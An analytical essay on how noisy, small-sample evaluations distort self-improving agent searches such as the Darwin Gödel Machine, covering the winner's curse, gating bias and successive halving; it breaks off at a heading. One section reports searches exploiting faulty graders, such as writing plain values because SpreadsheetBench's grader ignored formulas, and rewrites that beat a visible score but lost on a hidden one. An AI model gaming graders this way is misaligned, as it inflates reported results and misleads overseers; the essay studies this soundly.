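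The Hyperagents paper and documentation give different formulas for the penalty on agents that already have children. The paper multiplies an agent's weight by the same factor as before, 1/(1 + n), where n is its number of children. The code quoted in the documentation uses e^(−(n/8)³) instead. After four children, the paper's formula cuts the weight to 20%, while the code's leaves 88%. After 16, the code's formula leaves about 0.03%, compared with 6% under the paper's. (The documentation gives 0.6% for the code's formula, which is an arithmetic error.) A lucky agent could therefore have many more children under the code's rule before the penalty took effect. It is unclear which version produced the published results.

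Weng and colleagues do not choose parents by lottery. They rank all agents by

α × √novelty

and always take the top two. An agent's novelty is the average difference between the tasks it solves and those solved by the four agents most like it. They measure the difference by cosine distance, which is 0 when two agents solve exactly the same tasks and 1 when they have none in common.

Luck can affect this ranking through both the score and the novelty. If two identical agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task, they will solve different tasks by chance, and the distance between them will be about 0.5. Luck's effect on novelty is also limited, because an agent's novelty falls when its children solve the same tasks as it does.

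Zhang and colleagues tested a greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always modifies the agent with the highest score. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the normal search, and 30.0% on Polyglot, compared with 38.0%. They see this as further evidence that lower-scoring agents can be stepping stones to better ones. But a greedy search is also the most likely to get stuck with an agent that scored well by luck, which would produce the same pattern, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

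### Scores from different numbers of tasks

Gates make some scores in the archive less reliable than others, because agents attempt different numbers of tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search, some agents have scores from 60 tasks and others from 200. The gap is wider on Polyglot, where agents that fail the gate have attempted only 10 tasks.

Taking such scores at face value can produce odd results. A Polyglot agent that solves four of its 10 tasks fails the gate with a score of 40%, which is higher than the 38.0% the search's best agent scored on the 50-task set. A gate also corrects good luck more often than bad luck. An agent that gets lucky on its first 10 tasks gets more tests, and its score tends to come down. An agent that could solve 40% of tasks but solves only two of its first 10 gets no more tests, so its score stays at 20%.

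In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues count every task an agent did not attempt as a failure. The code gets the same result by multiplying the agent's score on the tasks it attempted by the fraction of tasks attempted, which the *domain utils* documentation page lists as 10/60 for Polyglot, 10/100 for paper review and 3/6 for robotics. An agent that solves four of 10 Polyglot tasks gets 40% × 10/60, or 6.7%, the same as four out of 60.

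Counting untested tasks as failures prevents little-tested agents from rising to the top, but it lowers their scores sharply. Consider two agents that can both solve 40% of Polyglot tasks. One solves four of its first 10, gets no more tests, and scores 6.7%. The other solves five, gets the remaining 50 tasks, solves 20 of them, and scores 41.7%. If the three best agents in the archive average 35%, the second agent's sigmoid value is about 12 times the first's, because it solved one more task in the first round. An agent with a true rate of 40% has a 63% chance of solving four or fewer of the first 10 tasks.

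The penalty has less effect in the other domains. When the gate requires only one success, an agent that fails it already has a score of zero, which scaling does not change. The penalty can still matter when a search covers several domains. An agent that predicts seven of its first 10 papers correctly but cannot write a working robot reward misses the larger tests in both domains, and its training score for paper review drops from 70% to 7%.

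The code also seems to underrate the starting agent. According to HyperAgents, the code always scales down that agent's score, no matter how many tasks the agent attempted. If the starting agent had attempted the whole Polyglot training set and scored 14%, the search would record 2.3% and choose the agent as a parent less often than its results justify.

HarnessBank mostly avoids mixed scores because a candidate has to attempt the whole training set before it can enter the archive. The drawback is that candidates that fail the screening never become parents, which excludes many that might have led to better agents.

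A standard statistical remedy lies between trusting a small test completely and treating the missing tasks as failures. The search can pull each score towards the archive's average, and pull harder when the agent has attempted fewer tasks. If an agent has solved k of n tasks and the average success rate is a, the adjusted score is

(k + ma) / (n + m),

where m sets the strength of the pull. It is as if every agent had already attempted m extra tasks and done averagely well on them. A value of m = 20 would suit an archive with an average of 25% in which agents' true rates have a standard deviation of about 9 points. An agent that solved 4 of 10 tasks would then get 30.0%. For 24 of 60 the adjusted score would be 36.3%, and for 80 of 200 it would be 38.6%. All three agents have a raw score of 40%, but the search would now prefer the ones with more evidence behind them, and the agent with only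 10 tests would still have a reasonable chance of becoming a parent.

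## How much of a measured gain is luck?

An agent's score depends partly on randomness in the model's answers and partly on which tasks the search happens to use. Picking the best of many scores adds a third source of error. It tends to favor lucky agents, so the winning score is usually too high.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the randomness in the answers prediction noise and the randomness in the choice of questions data noise. The two add up exactly. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and p is the average over all tasks, then the variance of one run on a random task is

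p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ.

The average on the right is the prediction noise, and the variance of pᵢ is the data noise.

A hypothetical agent always solves 100 of 500 tasks, never solves another 200, and solves the remaining 200 half the time. Its true rate is 40%, and its total variance of 0.24 is the sum of 0.10 from prediction noise and 0.14 from data noise. On 60 random tasks, prediction noise alone would give a standard error of 4.1 points and data noise alone 4.8 points, which combine to 6.3. Running each of the 60 tasks four times reduces only the prediction noise, and the standard error falls to 5.2 points. Using the same 240 runs on 240 different tasks lowers it to 3.2 points or less.

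Most searches give every agent the same tasks, so the choice of tasks distorts the ranking mainly when the tasks suit some agents better than others. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 200 SWE-bench tasks come from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, with 153 from Django, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from Astropy. They do not seem unusually easy, since OpenHands, an open-source coding agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of them and 53.0% of the full benchmark. But a scaffold change that helped only with Django would look like a general improvement on these tasks, even if the search repeated them many times.

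### The winner's curse

Suppose a search produces 40 agents, each with a true success rate of 40%, and tests each one on its own random set of 60 tasks. Each score is roughly a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, and the best score is the largest of 40 such draws.

If Φ(z) is the chance that one draw falls below z, the chance that all 40 do is Φ(z)⁴⁰. Under this distribution, the largest draw averages 2.16. The best score should therefore exceed the true solve rate by about 2.16 standard errors, or 14 points. The top-scoring agent would appear to solve 54% of tasks, although no agent in the search solves more than 40%.

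The table gives the expected excess, in points, for other numbers of equally good agents and other test sizes:

| Agents compared | 60 tasks each | 200 tasks each | 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 40 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| 80 | 15 | 8 | 5 |

Doubling the number of agents from 40 to 80 adds little to the excess. The number of tasks matters more, because the excess is proportional to the standard error.

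The Darwin Gödel Machine tested about 41 agents on at least 60 SWE-bench tasks, which is close to this example, but its agents all attempted the same tasks. If 40 copies of the agent with 200 tasks it solves half the time attempted the same 60 tasks, their scores would differ only through prediction noise, and the best would beat the others' average by about 8.8 points rather than 14. If the agents had different strengths, the lead would fall between those two figures, because each agent would find different tasks easy.

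When all the agents are equally good, picking the one that scored highest by luck does not harm the search, but the reported result then includes a gain that isn't real.

### How much of a lead is real?

Agents usually do differ, so part of a high score reflects ability. If the agents' true rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation t, and the standard error of each score is s, then the expected true rate of an agent is

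average + (score − average) × t² / (t² + s²).

With a true spread of 5 points and noise of 6.3 points, the fraction is 25 / (25 + 39.7), or about 39%. An agent that scores 50% in an archive averaging 35% leads by 15 points, but only about 6 of those points are likely to be real, so its expected true rate is about 41%.

This is the same correction as adding m average results to each agent's record. A true spread of 5 points corresponds to an m of about 95, and 60 / (60 + 95) is again 39%. An archive with more varied agents needs a smaller correction. To estimate the true spread, a researcher can subtract the variance expected from noise from the variance of the measured scores.

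If every agent has attempted the same number of tasks, shrinking the scores lowers the estimated improvement but doesn't change the ranking. Among 40 agents with this spread, the truly best one should be about 10.8 points above average. The agent with the highest score on 60 tasks should have a measured score about 17 points above average, but its real lead over the average should be about 6.7 points. Choosing it therefore captures well over half of the available improvement, but the measured gain is about two and a half times the real one. With 200 tasks each, the real lead of the chosen agent rises to about 8.9 points.

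### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

A paired comparison gives both agents the same tasks and looks only at those that one solves and the other fails. Tasks that both solve or both fail reveal nothing about which agent is better. If the agents disagree on a share d of n tasks, and the gap between them is small, the standard error of the gap is about

√( d / n ).

If two agents each solve about 40% of tasks and disagree on one task in five, the standard error of the gap between their scores on n tasks is about √(0.2 / n). For a 5-point gap to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 2.5 points, which requires 320 tasks. The agents would disagree on 64 of them, with one agent solving 40 of those and the other 24.

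If each agent had its own random tasks, the variances of the two scores would add. The standard error would be √(0.48 / n), and the same comparison would require about 770 tasks per agent, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

Even 320 shared tasks are barely enough. When the true gap is exactly two standard errors, bad luck pushes the measured gap below that threshold half the time. Detecting a 5-point gap four times in five takes about 630 shared tasks. A search can often make do with less, because it only needs to choose the better agent more often than the worse one. For agents with a true gap of 5 points, the chance that the better one scores higher is roughly:

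| Tasks per agent | Same tasks | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 59% |
| 60 | 81% | 71% |
| 200 | 94% | 85% |

Some of the disagreement between two agents is prediction noise. The agent that solves 200 of the tasks half the time would get different results on one task in five if it took the benchmark twice. Wang measured prediction noise and data noise across many models and benchmarks and found that prediction noise is typically larger in paired comparisons. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for comparing two agents than for estimating one agent's score. If all the disagreement came from prediction noise, 80 shared tasks with four runs each would be as informative as 320 tasks with one run each.

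*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Miller (2024) on the advantage of paired analysis and Messing (2026) for a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, a gap of two reported standard errors would be 0.8 to 1.2 true standard errors.

### The drop on Polyglot

After the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot search, Zhang and colleagues tested its starting agent and its best agent on the full benchmark. The best agent's score fell from 38.0% on the 50 search tasks to 30.7% on all 225, while the starting agent's score barely changed. The gain between the two agents therefore shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5.

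Luck can't explain most of the improvement. The full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks, which inflates the comparison a little. If both agents got the same results on those 50 as before, the number solved among the other 175 tasks rose from 25 (14.3%) to 50 (28.6%). That increase is more than three standard errors, even without pairing the two agents' results by task.

The cause of the drop is harder to establish. It looks like the winner's curse, since only the agent picked for its score fell. The scaffold may also have adapted to the search tasks, because each proposed change draws on logs from tasks the agent failed and so can help with those tasks more than with others. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and saw no sign that any agent had memorized particular tests, but a change can favour the search tasks in subtler ways. A third possibility is that the 50 tasks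 happened to suit the later agents. The starting agent's score held steady, but this is only weak evidence against that possibility, because the score's standard error on 50 tasks is about 5 points.

One score on each set is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but running the best agent several more times on the same 50 tasks would help. An average near 31% would point to lucky runs, while an average near 38% would mean that the agent is better at those tasks than at the rest.

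### Can noisy scores find improvements at all?

Zeng, Lan and colleagues argue in *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) that these searches stall because their evaluations cannot identify the good changes the language model proposes. They define an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise.

The study covers seven methods, six models and four benchmarks, with 1,030 independent searches and more than 2.1 million test runs. Four of the methods improve text given to the agent, such as prompts, notes or "skills". The other three modify the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine is not among them. The benchmarks cover household tasks in a text-based simulator (ALFWorld), spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), questions about US Treasury documents (OfficeQA) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench).

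#### Differences between methods

Each search was repeated at least 8 times, and each final agent was tested 8 or 16 times. Retesting the same agent gave scores with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 4.5 points. Repeating the whole search added more variation, because each search ends with a different agent. In the worst case, the true ability of the final agents had a standard deviation of 12.3 points.

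The gains reported in published comparisons are usually too small to distinguish from luck. In 171 results from nine papers, the new method beat its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. None of these results came with an error bar, and only six averaged more than one search. To detect a true difference of 3.4 points 80% of the time, a researcher would need about five searches per method on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench. With one search per method, a researcher would pick the best of the four text methods on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

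#### Large gains and faulty graders

Some published gains are far too large to be noise, so Zeng and colleagues examined the largest ones on 12 benchmarks and found grading faults in eight of the benchmarks. SpreadsheetBench's grader, for example, read cells without calculating their formulas, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. A scaffold could gain about 30 points by telling the model to write plain values instead of formulas. In a mathematics benchmark, 85 questions included the option that a stronger result could be proved, and that option was correct every time.

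For each gain, they then added one sentence to the starting agent, stating the rule that seemed most responsible. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, that sentence alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain. After they repaired the faulty graders, the median gain on those benchmarks fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

Some of the gains survived. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, 5.5 to 7.6 points remained because the agents had become better at finding the right articles. Better retrieval also produced gains of 8 to 13 points on HoVer, a similar benchmark whose grader needed no repair. On ALFWorld, two of the scaffold methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the three models. The starting agent for ALFWorld could remember only its last two steps, and one search gained 29 points by changing only that limit.

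The ALFWorld case most resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose starting agent also had an obvious handicap, since it could edit a file only by replacing the whole file. A noisy evaluation can detect a fix for such a defect because the fix helps on many tasks at once. Smaller changes are harder to detect. On Terminal-Bench, a method called AHE, which rewrites an agent's code, averaged 4.1 points below its starting scaffold with one model, 0.8 below with another and 4.8 above with a third.

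#### Choosing between candidates

To test selection separately, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills for Terminal-Bench and ran each skill 16 times on each of 10 new tasks. On average the skills solved 49.2% of tasks, and the best solved 57.5%. The winner's curse could account for all of this 8.3-point lead, because with 160 runs each, the best of 100 equally good skills could be expected to lead by as much as 9.9 points. A better-controlled comparison picked the best skill for each task separately and estimated a success rate of 61.8%, against 58.4% if the skills were all equally good. Useful differences between skills therefore exist, but they are small.

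A test with another 100 skills and 11 tasks measured how often common selection rules pick the better of two skills. Choosing by the result of one run was right 49.7% of the time (±1.9 points). The two-run rules built into two of the methods were right 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the full record of a run did no better, at 45.4% to 49.0%.

The comparison behind these figures seems to work task by task, so each rule had only one or two passes or failures to use. With one run each and ties broken at random, the chance of picking the better skill is 50% plus half the difference in their success rates, so a 10-point difference gives only 55%. The result shows that one or two runs are nearly useless for detecting small differences, but not that a 60-task screen is. By the earlier calculation, such a screen has an 81% chance of ranking two agents correctly when they differ by 5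 points.

Complete searches provide stronger evidence. The two methods accepted changes based on one run on each of 18 validation tasks, and their recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points by the end of the search. When Zeng and colleagues retested every version on the same tasks, with eight runs per task, the real changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4. Nearly all of the recorded improvement came from the winner's curse, repeated at each step.

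They also tested whether better measurement would help. In 16 searches with one of these methods, they averaged 16 validation runs per task instead of using one. The final agents' mean test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single runs, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored as high as 80% by luck, and no later candidate could beat it, so the search stalled within four rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less exposed to this problem because its archive also accepts agents that score below the current best.

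Sixteen times as many runs is a lot for an average gain of 3 points. Zeng and colleagues suggest also tracking how an agent works, such as whether its checks reveal errors instead of hiding them. This measure had 13 to 57 times less variance than pass-or-fail results, but an agent that checks its work more carefully does not necessarily solve more tasks. Their evidence on choosing candidates comes only from Terminal-Bench and from changes to text, so it applies to searches over scaffold code only by analogy.

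### Scaffolds that lost to a majority vote

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found the same problem in searches that write scaffolds as code. Their scaffolds answered questions from AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, using up to 10 calls to a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. They compared two search systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with random sampling, in which a model writes 50 working scaffolds independently and the highest-scoring one is kept. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments imitated ADAS in their comparison with a fixed modifying agent.

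Each search scored its scaffolds on the 30 questions from 2024, asked three times each, and the final test used the 30 questions from 2025. Every winning scaffold scored more than 10 points lower on the test than in its search. The winners also did worse on the test than majority voting, which needs no search and takes the model's most common answer from five or 10 attempts at each question. Majority voting lost about 5 points, probably because the 2025 questions were harder. The winners' additional loss is what one would expect from selection. For scaffolds that solve 40% of questions, 90 answers give a standard error of up to 5.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds could then exceed its true rate by up to 11.6 points.

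Gideoni and colleagues retested the winners 10 times on each question. The winners' scores on the 2024 questions fell, and the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and random sampling disappeared. In a comparison of single evaluations, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold scored higher 49% of the time.

One proposed procedure is to test all scaffolds with few repeats and then retest roughly the top 20% with more. This takes an estimated half of the resources needed to give every scaffold the larger test. For the final result, the procedure calls for at least 300 answers (10 repeats of a 30-question test), reported with a 95% confidence interval. Reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 repeats of each question.

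To choose among the retested scaffolds, they use what they call the probability of dominance. For scaffold A₁ and its rivals A₂ to A_M, this is

P(A₁ > A₂, A₃, …, A_M),

the chance that one evaluation of A₁ scores higher than one evaluation of every rival. One can estimate it by repeatedly drawing a recorded score for each scaffold and counting how often A₁ wins. With both changes, random sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners on the test and did about as well as a majority vote of 10.

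The retesting is easier to justify than the new measure. Gideoni and colleagues compare a scaffold that always scores 20% with one that scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise. The first usually scores higher, but the second has the higher average, at 20.8%. Someone who wants to solve as many tasks as possible over many uses should prefer the second. Their experiment changed both the amount of testing and the selection rule, so it does not show how much the rule contributed.

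### Evidence that some gains are real

Lucky selection cannot explain a gain on tasks and models that the search did not use. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of Polyglot, while the starting agent solved 14.2%. The difference is almost four standard errors, and the agent from a search on Polyglot itself scored only slightly higher, at 30.7%. Much of what the SWE-bench search found must therefore be useful for programming in general.

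Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The best Polyglot agent solved 49 of 200 SWE-bench tasks (24.5%), compared with 40 (20.0%) for the starting agent. That nine-task difference could easily be luck.

The results with other models are similarly mixed. The SWE-bench agent's 40.5-point gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far too large to be chance, and its 10-point gain with o3-mini probably isn't chance either. The Polyglot agent, which was tested with o3-mini during the search, gained almost nothing with stronger models. Its score rose from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or three more tasks out of 225 each time. Differences this small are well within the noise, although Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements carry over. The changes made during the Polyglot search may work around weaknesses of o3-mini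 that the Claude models do not share.

The three Polyglot searches averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which shows that the method's success was not a single fluke. But these scores come from the search subset, where they match 19, 21 and 21 solved tasks out of 50. The agent that solved 19 scored 38.0% on the subset and fell to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Repeating a search does not remove the winner's curse, because each search again selects a top score that is partly luck. The close agreement between the three scores is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the highest of many scores varies less from one search to the next than a single agent's score does. If the other two winners also lost 7.3 points, the three would average about 33% on the full benchmark, still more than twice the starting agent's score.

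In a broader check, Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Beneath the Surface*, 2026) ran four search methods with two scaffolds on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of 97 banking tasks. They then tested each of the 16 final agents eight times on every task. Eleven had a higher average success rate than the agent they started from, and ten improved on tasks the search had never used.

The results depended heavily on the method. Hyperagents and AHE improved the average in all eight of their cases, by 1.8 to 6.6 points. In seven of those cases, they also improved on the unused tasks. The other two methods, which mainly turn lessons from past attempts into reusable instructions, improved the average in only three of eight cases. The four largest gains, all on the banking tasks, were each about three standard errors, but several of the smaller gains could be noise.

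These gains are much smaller than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points on SWE-bench. The starting point probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues began with MiniSWE and Codex, two established coding agents, and with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the Darwin Gödel Machine. With fewer obvious defects to repair, a search has to find improvements of a few points, which are the hardest to tell from luck.

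## Which improvements does cheap screening favour or miss?

Small tests detect large improvements fairly reliably but can hardly detect small ones, so a search that depends on these tests tends to build on large improvements. Suppose a parent solves 40% of tasks and the search scores parent and child on independent random samples of tasks. The table gives the chance that the child scores higher, counting a tie as half.

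| True difference between child and parent | 10 tasks each | 60 tasks each | 200 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points better | 75% | 95% | over 99% |
| 2 points better | 54% | 59% | 66% |
| 2 points worse | 46% | 41% | 34% |

Testing the parent and child agents on the same 60 tasks makes small differences only slightly easier to detect. If their results differ on one task in five, a child that is 2 percentage points better scores higher about 64% of the time.

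Now suppose a search tries 10 changes worth 15 points each, 100 worth 2 points, and 100 that cost 2 points, and keeps every child that outscores its parent on 60 separate tasks. It keeps nearly all the large improvements. It also keeps 59 of the small ones and 41 of the harmful ones. The small improvements were worth 200 points in total, more than the large ones, but the search ends up with a net 36 points from them. (Real gains do not add up this neatly, but the proportions are about right.)

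The Darwin Gödel Machine is less strict, since a child can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. But it still favours large improvements when it chooses parents. Compared with a childless agent that scores 40%, one that scores 55% is 2.3 times as likely to become a parent, and one that scores 42% is only 1.15 times as likely. Moderately good luck on 60 tasks can make an agent 1.5 times as likely to be chosen, a much larger effect than that of a real 2-point improvement.

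### Why common faults are easier to find

A change's effect on the score is the share of tasks it affects multiplied by the gain on those tasks. A fix that raises the success rate by 50 points on 30% of tasks raises the score by 15 points, while one with the same gain on 4% of tasks raises it by 2. About two in three random samples of 10 tasks will include none of that 4%, so screening on those samples cannot detect the second fix.

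A fault in SpreadsheetBench's grader gave Zeng and colleagues something close to a natural experiment on this. Before the grader was repaired, all eight searches with one method and model discovered the rule about writing plain values instead of formulas, which was worth 30 points. After the repair, the rule was still worth about 6 points, because some formulas use functions that the repaired grader cannot calculate. On the validation set of 39 tasks, 6 points is two or three tasks. Only two of the 12 agents evolved with the repaired grader kept the rule.

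This fits the idea that searches lose small gains, but screening was not the only cause. The later searches used different models. Six of the 12 agents also had the rule in their instructions, so in at least four cases the rule survived selection but the model did not follow it.

### Three projects out of twelve

The choice of tasks adds another bias. The search used only three of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects: Django, a framework for building websites; Sphinx, which generates documentation; and Astropy, a library for astronomers. The lists published by Zhang and colleagues show which projects each stage used.

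| Stage | Django | Sphinx | Astropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 tasks | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Next 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Last 140 | 118 | 0 | 22 |
| All 200 | 153 | 25 | 22 |

The other nine projects include the mathematics library SymPy and the plotting library Matplotlib. A change that helps only with those nine cannot raise an agent's score at any stage, though it can lower the score if it makes the agent worse on the remaining projects.

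The set of 50 is meant to represent the whole benchmark, but it covers only two projects, so it can be representative only in other respects, such as difficulty. The last 140 tasks do not look like a random sample either. They include no Django task numbered above 14855, while the first 10 tasks include two, so Zhang and colleagues may have taken the 140 in order from an alphabetical list.

The mix of projects also changes between stages. Sphinx makes up 42% of the first 60 tasks but 12.5% of all 200, so solving five more Sphinx tasks adds 8.3 points to a 60-task score but only 2.5 to a 200-task score. By contrast, an agent that is unusually good at Astropy gets no credit for it until it ranks in the top two on the other projects, and even then solving seven more Astropy tasks adds only 3.5 points.

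How much this matters depends on how specialised the changes are. The instructions for suggesting changes rule out anything specific to one repository, so few candidates are likely to help only one project. But a general tool can still help some projects more than others. For example, a tool for inspecting numerical arrays would probably help more with Astropy than with Django.

The Polyglot sets are more balanced. Both the first 10 tasks and the set of 50 include all six languages, although C++ has only four tasks in the larger set.

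### What the search selected

The first three changes in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent repair obvious faults. The first checks the agent's patch (its proposed edit to the code) before the agent submits it. If the patch is empty or changes only test files, the system resets the code and the agent tries again, up to three attempts in total. The next two add tools for viewing and replacing part of a file.

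It takes very few tasks to reveal faults like these. An empty patch always fails, and if an agent returned one on 20% of tasks, a set of 10 would contain at least one such failure about 89% of the time. Clumsy file handling can interfere with almost any task.

The selected changes are what one would expect if screening favoured large and common gains. They do not prove this bias, because a perfect evaluation might have selected them too. The starting agent was deliberately simple, so repairing its obvious defects may have been the most useful improvement.

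The way the system generates changes also favours large, general ones before any candidate is tested. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a failed attempt, the agent's patch and the test results, then suggests one "high-impact" improvement to the agent's general coding ability. Separating this bias from the effect of screening would require comparing the changes o1 proposed with those that did well in the archive.

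Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different model and a much stricter gate. On five of their seven benchmarks, a single kind of failure accounted for 49% to 88% of the starting agent's failures, and a fix aimed at that failure produced a statistically clear gain on unused tasks. In the most common of these failures, which closely resembles the empty patch, the model used up its reasoning budget and returned an empty turn. The fix that worked turned reasoning off only after this had happened.

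Only one of the gains on the two benchmarks with more varied failures was clear. The other, 5.1 points on 26 SWE-bench tasks, was only 0.78 standard errors above zero. If the scatter stayed the same, a gain of that size would need about 160 tasks to reach the 1.96 standard errors that the gate requires.

### Gains that are easy to miss

A large improvement on rare, hard tasks can barely move the average. One agent that Wang and colleagues tested learned to copy a damaged database's log before trying to repair it. The starting agent had failed that recovery task in all eight attempts, and the new agent succeeded in seven. On an 89-task benchmark, this adds 1 point to the average. But the new agent did worse on other tasks, and its overall success rate fell by 1.8 points, so a gate based on the average would probably have rejected it.

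All 16 final agents in that study became able to solve some tasks and unable to solve others. An archive can help here because a later agent may inherit the gains and repair the losses. Weng and colleagues' novelty term also gives some credit for solving unusual tasks, but solving one more task changes the term very little.

Other changes help only an agent's descendants. Nearly half of the new agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search could no longer edit code. Reorganising an agent's code so that later edits break it less often could therefore be very valuable, but it would not help the agent itself solve any benchmark task. The parent-selection formula even slightly disfavours such an agent, because an agent's weight falls with each working child it produces. More generally, an agent's score is a weak guide to how good its descendants will be.

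Some changes may also help only when combined with others. Wang and colleagues separately added two parts of an agent evolved on Terminal-Bench 2 to the starting agent, which solved 69.9% of tasks. One part told the agent to rebuild the testing environment and rerun failed checks, and the other installed software needed for such checks. The scores were 69.1% and 68.0%, so a gate would probably have rejected both. The complete evolved agent scored 72.6%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the losses are small enough to be noise and the complete agent may have contained other useful changes. Parts can also interfere with each other. In two agents evolved on banking tasks, the combined gain was more than 6 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

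Time limits could hide improvements that make an agent work longer. Zeng and colleagues gave agents two hours per task on Terminal-Bench, then rescored the same runs as if the benchmark's usual limits of 15 to 30 minutes had applied. The average success rate fell from 49.2% to 39.7%, and on one task it fell from 41.4% to 4.8%.

The shorter limits did not make the 100 skills in that experiment harder to tell apart, though. The best skill led the average by 8.4 points with the short limits and 8.3 with the long one. The experiment did not require any skill to show a benefit specifically on long runs, so short limits might still disadvantage a change designed for them. The Darwin Gödel Machine selected repeated attempts despite its time limit, so such limits do not always disadvantage longer runs.

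### Re-testing rejected candidates

Researchers could measure the bias directly by testing the candidates that a search rejected on many more tasks and checking which kinds of improvement the screening had missed. Several studies do part of this.

Wang and colleagues assembled 16 pools of four agents, each containing a starting agent and three evolved from it. They applied a strict gate to results from two runs on each of 19 or 20 tasks, then identified the best agent in each pool from eight runs on each of 20 or 27 other tasks. The gate kept the best agent in six pools. In three of those, the best agent was the starting agent, which the procedure always keeps. Of the 13 pools in which an evolved agent was best, the gate kept it in three.

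The methods' original gates kept the best agent in 15 of the 16 pools, but three of the four methods accept every working candidate, so this is limited evidence that the gates select well.

The strict gate's limit on losses caused part of its trouble. Besides requiring a higher average than the current agent's, the gate averaged the drops in success rate across all tasks, counting gains as zero, and rejected a candidate if the result exceeded 5 points. If two identical agents each solve a task half the time, two runs apiece produce an average drop of about 19 points on that task by chance. Six such tasks in a panel of 20 would put an identical agent over the limit on average. A rule meant to protect existing abilities can therefore reject many agents because of bad luck. The "best" agents were also partly lucky, since their scores came from 160 to 216 runs each and had standard errors of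 up to about 4 points.

Zeng and colleagues re-tested all 100 skills in a pool, including those a selection rule would reject. They found that 30.5% of the pool made the agent worse, compared with 62.1% of the skills the rule accepted after a single run. The 62.1% figure has a margin of error of 43 points, so it does not show that the rule was worse than choosing at random.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists proposals that its searches rejected. Some scored only 0.004 to 0.007 below the current agent, a small gap compared with the variation between runs, so a few may have been harmless or useful. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that were graded had beaten the current agent on the score that agent could see but lost to it on a hidden one.

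Luo and colleagues also report that on GDPval, a benchmark of office work, the agent that did best on the test had ranked below the winner in training. It gained 11.5 points on the test, while the training winner gained 9.2. The published percentages are consistent with 58 tasks attempted three times each. If so, the difference is four successes out of 174 attempts, which could easily be luck.

None of these studies sorts the rejected candidates by the kind of improvement they offered, so the size of the bias remains unknown. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive would be a good place to measure it. About 35 of its working agents were probably never tested on more than 60 tasks. Testing them on the other 440 would take about 15,400 runs, which would cost roughly $90,000 at the original price but less than $1,000 at 6 cents per run. But the cheaper test would need a different model, and some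 of the agents' changes might not help that model.

### Easy to detect, but still useful

Gains that are easy to detect can also generalise, as the SWE-bench agent's success on Polyglot suggests. Wang and colleagues had more mixed results with stronger starting agents. When they tested their 16 evolved agents on benchmarks not used in the searches, the average success rate rose for seven and fell for nine.

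Successful transfer shows that the selected changes were useful, but not whether the search missed better ones, because the final agent doesn't include them.

Zhang and colleagues ran a Polyglot search using only Python tasks. Its best agent was slightly better at Python than the agent from the ordinary search and worse at the other languages, but it still beat the starting agent by a wide margin on languages the search had never tested. Using only Python tasks seems to have biased the search towards Python without preventing it from finding general improvements, at least on Polyglot.

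## Does successive halving suit a search that keeps producing new agents?

The gates in the published searches use cutoffs chosen by judgement, such as 40% or the top two. Successive halving is a standard alternative that needs no threshold. It runs a few tests on every candidate, drops the worse half, gives the survivors more tests and repeats.

Successive halving comes from a problem in statistics called best-arm identification. A player faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with different, unknown payout rates, and has a limited number of pulls before having to name the machine with the highest average payout. Winnings along the way don't count. In an agent search, each agent is a machine and each evaluation run is a pull. In *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) proposed successive halving for a player with a fixed number of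 pulls, and another method for a player who must reach a given level of confidence.

*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied successive halving to choosing the settings used to train a machine-learning model. It typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than simpler methods. In that problem, a longer test trains the model further, so an early score can mislead because some models learn slowly at first. A coding agent does not change between its tenth task and its hundredth, so more tests only make its score more precise. This makes agent evaluation closer to the original slot-machine problem.

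### Eighty agents and 2,400 runs

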